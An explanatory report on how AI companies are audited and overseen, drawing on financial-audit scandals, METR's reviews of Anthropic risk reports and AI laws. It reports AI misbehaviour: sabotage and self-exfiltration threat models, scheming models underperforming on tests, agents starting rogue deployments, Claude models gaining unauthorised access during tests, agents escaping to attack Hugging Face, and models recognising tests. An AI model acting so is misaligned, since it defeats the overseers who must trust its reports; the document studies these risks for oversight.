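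BaFin did not choose or pay EY, and Wirecard was not BaFin's client. Yet BaFin's actions gave investors another reason to trust Wirecard. Somebody unsure about the newspaper's allegations could point to ten years of clean audits and a regulator investigating the accusers. Neither EY nor BaFin had directly verified that the money existed. The affair also shows how a clean report can weaken other warnings, because an official who believes the audit has reason to think the critics are lying.

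### Do reputation and liability keep auditors honest?

Defenders of payment by the audited company argue that an auditor has too much to lose from a false report. *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness* sets out the similar argument that rating agencies depend so heavily on investors' trust that no single fee could be worth risking it. Andersen's figures seem to support this. Its worldwide revenue was about $9.3 billion in 2001, so Enron's $52 million in fees was less than 1% of the total. A firm acting in its own long-term interest should have dropped Enron long before risking the rest of its business.

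However, individual partners conducted the audit, not the firm as a whole. The partner in charge of a huge client may owe most of his standing and income to it, while all his colleagues share the damage if the firm loses its good name. He may also expect to have moved on before anybody discovers any problem with the audit. A firm can reduce this conflict by having a separate group of partners make the final decision on difficult questions. Andersen had such a group, but the partners working on Enron overruled or ignored some of its advice.

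Reputation also works only if the people who choose auditors want accuracy. In Gujarat the plants were the customers, and many of them wanted a reading just under the limit, so a reputation for leniency could bring in business. But Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more, even in Gujarat. They think reputation should work better in markets with a few large firms, though they consider the American record proof that reputation isn't reliable without a regulator.

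The size of the effects in the other studies fits a moderate version of the defence. Factories that paid for their own audits got 8% fewer recorded violations, and S&P's ratings rose by a fifth of a category. If only fees mattered, the differences would probably be much larger. Large auditing companies and rating agencies have reputations to protect, which probably limits the bias without removing it. The contrast with Gujarat is only suggestive, because the trial there changed much more than who paid the auditor.

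Legal liability has the same weakness as reputation, because it takes effect only after somebody discovers the failure. The liability may also be small. When EY audited Wirecard, German law limited an auditor's liability for negligence to €4 million for each audit of a listed company. Parliament raised the limit after the scandal. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies. Andersen's punishment was far heavier, but it left only four firms able to audit most of the largest companies. Those firms know that a government may hesitate to destroy another of them.

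### Who should pay for audits of AI companies?

An outside evaluator hired by an AI company can depend on that company much as auditors in Gujarat depended on the firms that paid them. Brundage and colleagues want payment arrangements that reduce this dependence, and standard terms of engagement so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor. They also call for a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval.

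The evidence from other industries suggests a new payment system in which developers pay a compulsory levy into a common pool, in proportion to their size or spending. A separate body would use the pool to pay evaluators a fixed fee and would assign them to companies. It would also pay a second team to repeat some of the tests. The levy would probably achieve the least on its own, because a company that could still pick its evaluator could reward a lenient one with more work.

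Such a system would be harder to run for AI than the one in Gujarat was for textile plants. Hundreds of plants can share dozens of auditors who all measure the same pollutants, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and few organisations have the skills to evaluate their models. Random assignment does little good if only two evaluators are available and one has just hired staff from the developer. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when audits are complex, but a long assignment gives the auditor and the developer more time to become friendly.

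Other payers have their own interests. Insurers would want to know about risks that lead to claims, but might care less about harms that their policies exclude. A government that hopes its own AI industry will beat foreign rivals may not welcome a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers should all help fund separate checks on the quality of audits. Having several payers would make it harder for any one of them to suppress bad news, as long as none could end the funding alone. The PCAOB's recent history suggests that the body in charge of these checks would also need protection from sudden funding cuts and from the replacement of its leaders.

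None of this would stop a company from deceiving an honest evaluator. Financial auditors have a weak record of detecting fraud, even though they have professional standards, legal rights to information and more than a century of practice. In Gujarat, the second team could visit the plant without warning and take its own sample from the outlet pipe. A second team at an AI company would need evidence that is equally hard for the company to stage, such as records taken directly from its computers or a copy of the model its staff actually use.

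## What do outside evaluators of AI companies rely on?

The outside evaluator METR has published several reviews of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. METR usually states what it saw and what Anthropic could change before publication. In October 2025, May 2026 and October 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic that a particular risk was low. Its reasons were different each time, and much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

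### The first review and its checklist

A *risk report* is an AI company's argument about how large the risks from its own models are. Anthropic wrote a pilot report in the summer of 2025 about sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that help cause a later catastrophe. The report considered nine ways this could happen, such as a model hiding a weakness in code for a future model to exploit, or copying itself out of the company's control. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It argued that Opus 4 was unreliable on long tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex ones and was unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals.

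METR saw much more than the public did when it wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal team's draft review of it, and samples of data from Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour. It also shared the evidence it had used to decide that Opus 4 fell below one of its own danger thresholds. METR also had its own earlier estimates of how long a task these models could complete.

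METR also sent Anthropic an *assurance checklist*, which asked the company to confirm assumptions that METR expected its judgement to depend on. In following up on some of the answers, METR asked about the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. If training had pressured the model to make its reasoning look innocent, innocent reasoning would be weak evidence, and an outsider can't tell from the reasoning alone whether this happened. METR also asked how Anthropic had checked its monitors' accuracy, and whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls. METR published the checklist but was unable to publish the answers.

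Direct questions make it harder to mislead by omission. If a regulator had asked Cruise whether its taxi moved again after stopping, the company would have had to tell the truth or lie. A lie in writing is also riskier than an omission, since a colleague may later expose it. But direct questions do little to stop somebody willing to take that risk, and they don't help when an employee sincerely gives a wrong answer.

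METR could check Anthropic's reasoning without taking anything on trust. Anthropic had cited the ease of tricking Opus 4 into ignoring its safeguards as a sign of limited ability, but METR thought this was barely evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by performing badly in tests, and METR described ways it might gain. METR's main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be pursuing bad aims almost by instinct, without written reasoning that would reveal them. An earlier version of METR's review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised its report, METR listed three significant problems and nine minor ones. METR still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable.

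### A correct conclusion with weak support

In February 2026 Anthropic published a broader risk report. One section argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Its evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's own staff used Claude Opus 4.6.

In its May review, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because Anthropic had asked too few people, offered answers that were too coarse and framed the questions badly. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Earlier research by METR had shown that people find it hard to answer such questions accurately. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could become dangerous sooner, by greatly speeding up research before it could replace the researchers.

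METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 was released. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported it automating an important field.

The weak survey did little harm for Opus 4.6 because the conclusion was probably right anyway. Using the same method on a more capable model is riskier. Suppose such a survey detects a dangerous ability one time in five when the model has it, and never raises a false alarm. If there is a 2% chance that today's model has the ability, a survey that finds nothing lowers it to 1.6%, and "very low" is a fair description. If the chance for a later model is 30%, the same result lowers it only to about 26%. A method that detected the ability nine times out of ten would lower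 it to about 4%, but both methods would have looked equally successful on today's model.

A reader who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic might conclude that the company had a reliable way of measuring the risk. METR guards against this by grading the argument separately from the conclusion. It also published its original review alongside an updated one, and recommended the original. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of an earlier report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March, and listed the differences between its reviews. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before Anthropic responded to its criticism.

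### When the tests become too easy

In May, the conclusion had held because of METR's own tests, but those tests soon became less useful. In June, METR (2026) tried to find an upper limit to Claude Mythos 5's abilities by testing it on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, but could not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve.

METR had to rely on the general trend in AI progress and a small amount of information from Anthropic. It judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident. Less than a year earlier, Anthropic had been able to argue that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks longer than tens of minutes.

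When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from the company: scores on 212 benchmarks (standardised tests), answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own, including one in which the model carried out open-ended research and wrote a report. METR had access to the model for ten business days and could read its reasoning.

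The 212 scores all describe one model and reached METR through one company, Anthropic, so many of them could be distorted at once if the model held back on purpose or the company made a mistake in running its tests. But Anthropic had a commercial reason not to understate what its new model could do. Outsiders can rerun any of the benchmarks that are public on the released model, but they have no comparable way to check the interview.

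METR did this work unpaid, so it had no fee to lose. It still needed Anthropic's permission to test the model before release. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. That text appeared in the *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with the model.

When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 on the same terms three weeks later, it said it was not assessing whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies or whether the model was misaligned. Someone who finds an outside evaluator's summary in a company's safety document could easily assume that it covered both. In November, METR (2026) published an evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, and Anthropic had again been able to edit the text. METR had made its observations in September, when it thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

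The October review involved no testing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's argument that its models, as of July, were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they took its facts on trust. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

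Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. They attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk.

An inspector might similarly judge a boiler safe because the plant has too little coal to overheat it, even though she doubts that the safety valve works. Her conclusion would be correct only until the next coal delivery. AI companies keep making their models more capable, and the evidence of the models' limits is getting weaker. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic's clearest tests of its models had become too easy to show further progress.

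### The filters that were off for eleven months

An evaluator who relies on a company's report can't learn from it about problems the company hasn't noticed. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed a problem that the company had previously missed and that had made the February edition wrong.

Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on the platforms through which contractors gave feedback on the models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that somebody planning an attack could probably have got a job with one of these vendors.

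The cause was a setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use. It stopped the filters from blocking anything and from recording what they would have blocked. Dangerous conversations on these platforms would have raised no alarm, and a reviewer could have found them only by reading the original transcripts, so the absence of alarms was no evidence that the contractors were behaving well.

After Anthropic discovered the gap, it had another of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during the period. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations might have had both harmless and harmful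 uses. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the danger to the public. Since staff read only 92 transcripts, this conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 sorted the others.

In February, with the gap still open, Anthropic had rated the risk as very low. It had not considered the contractor platforms as a possible source of danger. In August it corrected the February rating to low and wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". This inference is sensible because a gap that goes unnoticed for eleven months is evidence that the company's own checks are poor at detecting such gaps.

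The February rating could be wrong without anyone lying because Anthropic's staff believed that the filters were running, much as the manager in the boiler town believed his misplaced gauge. An outside evaluator who relied on more documents or interviews would probably have made the same mistake. It would be better for the evaluator to ask for a list of all the ways people can access the models, log in through some of them and type a request that the filters should block. METR's May review of the February report covered automated research, so it did not check this part of the report.

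An outside tip in April revealed a second incident on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain a digital key and used it to access models outside their assigned work. These included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, which was exposed without the blocking filters for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning about it.

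Preparing for an outside review can also lead a company to find incidents it had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. An evaluation partner had built the tests and told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three such incidents in July. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set the search had missed and found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar or greater severity.

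These disclosures make Anthropic look worse than a company that has found nothing or kept quiet about what it found. Anthropic hoped that publishing its failures would prompt other developers to check for the same gaps, but The Next Web found that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. That could mean that the rivals' filters work, or that nobody has checked them.

### What each level of audit takes on trust

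The table sets out the four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues one by one.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Position in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Largely the company's own information, mainly about one system | Best existing practice, and the recommended starting point for leading developers |
| 2 | More non-public information and fewer of the company's statements, with more attention to risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
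| 3 | Fewer assumptions again, and a wider examination of systems and working practices | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would change the findings | Not yet feasible |

The reviews of Anthropic don't all fit one level. For the October 2025 review, METR saw non-public documents and questioned staff, which partly fits level 2. For the October 2026 review, it had one document and could not check the facts in it. The later review was more critical, so less access does not necessarily lead to a more lenient verdict.

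The filter gap shows why the higher levels cover the whole company. An auditor who tested only the released model would have found its filters working and might have concluded that Anthropic had the danger under control. Brundage and colleagues call this mistake an *abstraction error*, which means treating one part of a system as if it were the whole. A Level 2 auditor would be less likely to make it because they examine the company more broadly, but they could still miss the contractor platforms if nobody mentioned them.

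Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and want the finding to lapse when one of those assumptions stops being true. They warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. For example, METR's October review covered the models Anthropic had in July. By the time METR published it, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A conclusion that depends on a model's capabilities being limited should therefore specify which capabilities matter, so readers know when to stop relying on it.

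### A report on four companies

In May 2026 METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored its models.

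METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them hard to shut down. It expected the latter to become substantially easier for agents in the coming months. This conclusion is less comforting than "low risk". METR reached it by investigating a question across four companies instead of reviewing one company's argument.

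Some earlier agreements had required METR to submit evaluation reports to companies for approval. This time, the companies could decide which of their non-public facts METR could disclose, but they had no right to approve the report as a whole. METR sent them a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. The table compares these terms with those of two later pieces of work on Anthropic.

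| | Four-company report, May 2026 | Mythos 5.1 evaluation, September 2026 | Misalignment review, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Each company's most capable internal model | One new model, for ten business days | None |
| Company information | A wide range, on capabilities, use and monitoring | Benchmark scores, a questionnaire and an interview | The internal risk report |
| Company's power over the text | Redact its own non-public information, or withdraw | Review and edit, with METR's agreement to the final text | Veto or redact |

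In the four-company study, a company could also leave without METR telling the public, as long as it had not yet approved the use of its non-public information. A reader therefore can't tell whether a fifth company stayed out of the study or left after seeing an unwelcome draft. The county with untested boilers had the same difficulty, because a plant that showed no certificate might never have had one.

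METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. By its own account, some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any mention. METR was also fairly reluctant to contest redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

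METR stands by its findings, and its frankness about these compromises helps readers judge those findings. Its explanation also suggests that paying evaluators differently would not be enough to make them independent. A company that dislikes a critical report can refuse to take part in the next one, whoever pays for it, unless a law gives the evaluator a right of access.

### Why companies keep some evidence secret

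In its pilot report, Anthropic (2025) gave two reasons for redacting text: publication might help people misuse the models, or it might reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Both can be good reasons. If Anthropic had discovered the missing filters and announced them before fixing them, potential attackers would have learned where they could get a job to exploit the gap. Details of how a company trains its models could help competitors and might also speed up the development of more dangerous systems.

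METR examined the redactions in that report and found them justified on balance. The redactions were fairly small, and Anthropic had marked each one in the public version. The only ones that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, and how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR asked for a summary of this material, and Anthropic added some details to the public report. The public still had to trust METR's judgement, but METR had seen the full text and could state whether the missing parts mattered.

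Later redactions mattered more. The internal August report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that in November Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

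Anthropic also had a copy of its own model Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes. It called the section on misalignment candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had redacted all of an incident that was among the most informative about its models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published them. A Claude model's praise for a report on Claude models should carry little weight, but a person with the same access could check its objection to the redaction.

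Confidential evidence can reach people who can act on it without being made public. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public gets a summary. A few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material at the company under a strict confidentiality agreement, or software could summarise it for them. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could use such an arrangement. It can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but had not done so by mid-August 2026.

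## What can governments check for themselves under AI laws?

METR reviewed Anthropic's models on terms that Anthropic could have refused. A law can give an overseer powers that don't depend on a company's goodwill. How much control a law provides depends on what the company must report, whether officials may inspect or test anything themselves, what the penalty is for a false report, and which insiders may speak up.

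California, New York and the European Union (EU) have passed laws on the most capable AI models. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

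| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU), for the riskiest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company report? | A safety framework, a report on each new model, and serious incidents within 15 days | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours | Technical documents on request, and serious incidents without undue delay |
| May the government inspect or test? | The law gives no such power | The law gives no such power, but a new office can write rules | Yes |
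| What is the maximum fine for a false report? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Who may speak up from inside? | Staff who manage the most serious risks have special protection | Staff have the protection of general employment law | Staff and contractors have the protection of EU whistleblower law |

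### Reports without inspectors

Both state laws are about catastrophic risk, which broadly means the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits such risks, but it chooses its own tests and danger thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two states' requirements for frameworks and model reports as identical.

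An official who reads these documents can check whether the company's report fits its framework, but neither law lets her run her own tests. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details. In California they must keep the redacted material for five years, but they don't have to send it to the state.

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's mistaken rating in February 2026 would probably fall under this exception, because its staff believed that the filters on its contractor platforms were running. The exception is sensible, because a company that expected fines for honest mistakes would have a reason not to correct them. But a penalty for lying does not prevent errors that come from the company's own faulty evidence.

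The fines are also small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in about $96 million a week. If a misleading report let it release a model a week early and raised that week's revenue by 5%, it would gain about $4.8 million. That is nearly five times California's maximum fine for one violation. A company that cared only about money would not be deterred by the fine, even if it were certain to be caught.

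A duty to report incidents works only if the company notices them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. According to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Even a company that noticed such an attack at once might not have had to report it, because SB 53, as enacted, counts a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. An attack that hurt nobody would be reportable only on other grounds, such as the model having deceived its developer to get around safeguards.

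California had stronger powers under other laws. In September, the state served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena over the attack (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued the company, citing California's unfair competition and nuisance laws on the complaint's title page. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, but no court has yet ruled on that claim. Investigators can use a subpoena to get documents that a company would never volunteer, but they need a reason to issue one, and here the reason was an attack that had already happened.

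Employees could give the state an earlier warning. SB 53 protects employees whose job includes assessing or managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Such protection might have encouraged the FAA's representatives at Boeing to pass on what they knew about MCAS. New York's act has no similar section, though anybody may report an incident to the new office.

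That office could ask companies for more in future, because the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services, which houses it, "broad rulemaking and enforcement authority", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois lawmakers have passed a bill, SB 315, that differs from the other two states' laws mainly by requiring independent outside audits, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Kuang's *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has told state agencies to draft new safety rules, including an AI "kill switch" that he vetoed in 2024.

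### The EU's power to test models

The EU's law comes closest to letting the government check AI models for itself. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two state laws. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents from the developer. If these aren't enough to establish whether the developer is complying, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access to the model and its source code. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

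A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, which would be $150 million for a company with revenue of $5 billion.

The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the law. Signatories promise to send the AI Office a report on each of their riskiest models before release, and not to retaliate against staff who take concerns to the office. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, but they choose the evaluators and may go without if they can't find qualified ones or if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Meta declined to sign but must still comply with the law.

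A legal right to test helps a government office only if its staff know what to examine. For example, tests of Anthropic's released models would not have revealed the missing filters. In late 2026 it was too early to judge how well the Commission uses its powers, which were only a few months old.

### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 is less ambitious than any of these laws, but it has been in operation longer, and an outside body has checked the results. It covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers who use such software must arrange an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates about the software. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

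The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it picks 300 of 1,000 men and 210 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the auditor reports a ratio of 0.7 for women. The law sets no pass mark, though other laws against discrimination still apply. The auditor must not have helped build the software or have a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor, pays the fee and usually supplies the data.

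Employers also decide whether the law applies to them. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A company that gives the software's score slightly less weight than an interview can conclude that it needs no audit, and nobody outside the company can see how it weighs the two.

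An employer that has published no audit may have no such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may be breaking the law. The council in the county with untested boilers faced the same problem. In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) searched for audits from 391 employers and found 18, but they could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law.

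The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but candidates who don't know that software has screened them cannot complain about it. The department received two complaints in two years. When staff of the State Comptroller, New York's chief auditor, made test calls to the city's helpline to complain about hiring software, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department.

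The Comptroller's audit, published in December 2025, also repeated some of the city's own checks. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). If all 17 were real, the city had caught about 6% of them, and a clean report from the department would have lowered the odds of a breach by only about 6%. The city may have had good reasons to dismiss some of the cases, but even if only eight were real, it found about one in eight.

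The audit called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. Better reviews would help more with employers that publish something than with those that publish nothing, because the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to the Comptroller's summary (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

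Hidden users should be less of a problem for laws on the most capable models, because only a few companies can afford to train such models and a regulator can list them. Unread reports could be a problem under any of these laws, as they were in Gujarat before the trial.

### Two proposals for a federal law

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the main AI safety bill in the US Congress, would rely heavily on private evaluators. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It would require each of the largest developers to hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Department of Commerce. These are developers that, over three years, had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

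The evaluator would have a legal right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to describe any important limit on its access. At least every six months, it would send its report to the developer and the government at the same time. The developer could redact the public version but not the one that officials can request. These terms would be considerably better than those of METR's October review of Anthropic.

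The bill would also make companies report any loss of control within 72 hours, whether or not it hurt anybody. A knowingly false statement in a model report could cost up to $1 million for each day it stood. Officials would have no right to inspect a company or test a model themselves. The bill does not protect whistleblowers, although a broader draft from June did, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

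On 16 October 2026, Politico published a rival draft bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. It would also require outside evaluations, which *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) says would take place every 180 days. But evaluators would only have to register with the Department of Commerce, not obtain a licence. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Both proposals let developers pay their evaluators. Anthropic's forbids payment that depends on the result, while the FRONTIER Act leaves the rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest to the department.

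The proposals differ most on how the government could stop a dangerous model. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use on a preliminary judgement that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This first order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, but until the Secretary issued a final order, a court could lift the first one only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it with new findings.

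Under Anthropic's draft, the department would have to persuade a federal court before suspending a model. The court would give no special weight to the views of the department or the evaluator, and would have to consider the harm a suspension would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

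*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a statement in which Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defends the role of the courts. Cimino wrote that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs a safeguard against abuse, but that the bar must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. The worry about abuse is reasonable, since a government could use a 45-day suspension to punish a company it disliked. Mowshowitz replies that some mistakes with AI can't be undone, so officials should act first and argue in court afterwards. The right choice depends on which error is worse, and when a risk is both catastrophic and imminent, wrongly suspending a model for a few weeks seems less harmful than acting too late.

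Both proposals would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports. Cimino called Anthropic's wording on this "not precise enough", and Anthropic has promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act was before a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

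### Should governments rely on private evaluators?

Supporters of private evaluation think evaluators have skills and capacity that a government department would struggle to build. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* makes this case, and adds that competition gives specialists a reason to do better work. The FRONTIER Act also avoids writing detailed technical standards into law. Tests of AI go out of date quickly, as METR's did with Mythos 5, so a test written into law could soon be useless. Fathom, a group that backs the bill, argues that licensed evaluators can keep improving their methods while the government revokes the licences of those whose work proves unreliable.

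A developer that chooses its evaluator can choose a lenient one. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects that without licences, auditors would compete to offer the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. The Gujarat trial supports his prediction, though it also changed things other than who chose the auditor.

Licensing evaluators helps only if the government can find out which ones are lenient. Under the FRONTIER Act, an evaluator would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and the developer had failed to fix it. This rule creates a good incentive, but officials would usually learn about such weaknesses from the evaluator itself. Lawsuits would add little pressure, because the bill protects licensed evaluators from nearly all claims over catastrophic harm.

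The bill does offer one way around this, since the department could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce an evaluator's findings, much like the back-checks in Gujarat. But those were routine and random, while the bill lets officials decide whether to order any repeats. They would need enough expert staff to do this well. The bill would fund the register of developers through fees but provides no money for licensing evaluators or checking their work. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* makes a similar criticism in its title.

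Private evaluators also lack the powers of an official investigator. If a developer withheld records in breach of the bill, the evaluator could note the gap in its report and refer the matter to the attorney general, who could sue. The evaluator could not issue a subpoena, and the bill gives it no right to records held by other companies, such as the vendors that supplied Anthropic's contractors. Mowshowitz warns that the evaluator a developer picks may be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

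A government can use private evaluators for routine work and still keep the right to evaluate models itself. EU law already combines the two, because developers who sign the Code arrange outside evaluations and the AI Office can run its own. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has some of the skills to do this, but the FRONTIER Act would not give it the right to test a model.

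## Can an AI system mislead the people who test it?

A government with the power to test a model still has to interpret the results, which is harder if the model can recognise a test. Volkswagen's cars could recognise a laboratory test only because engineers wrote software for that purpose. An AI model may recognise a test from its content. For example, it may infer that there is no real customer because the messages are tidier than those real people write.

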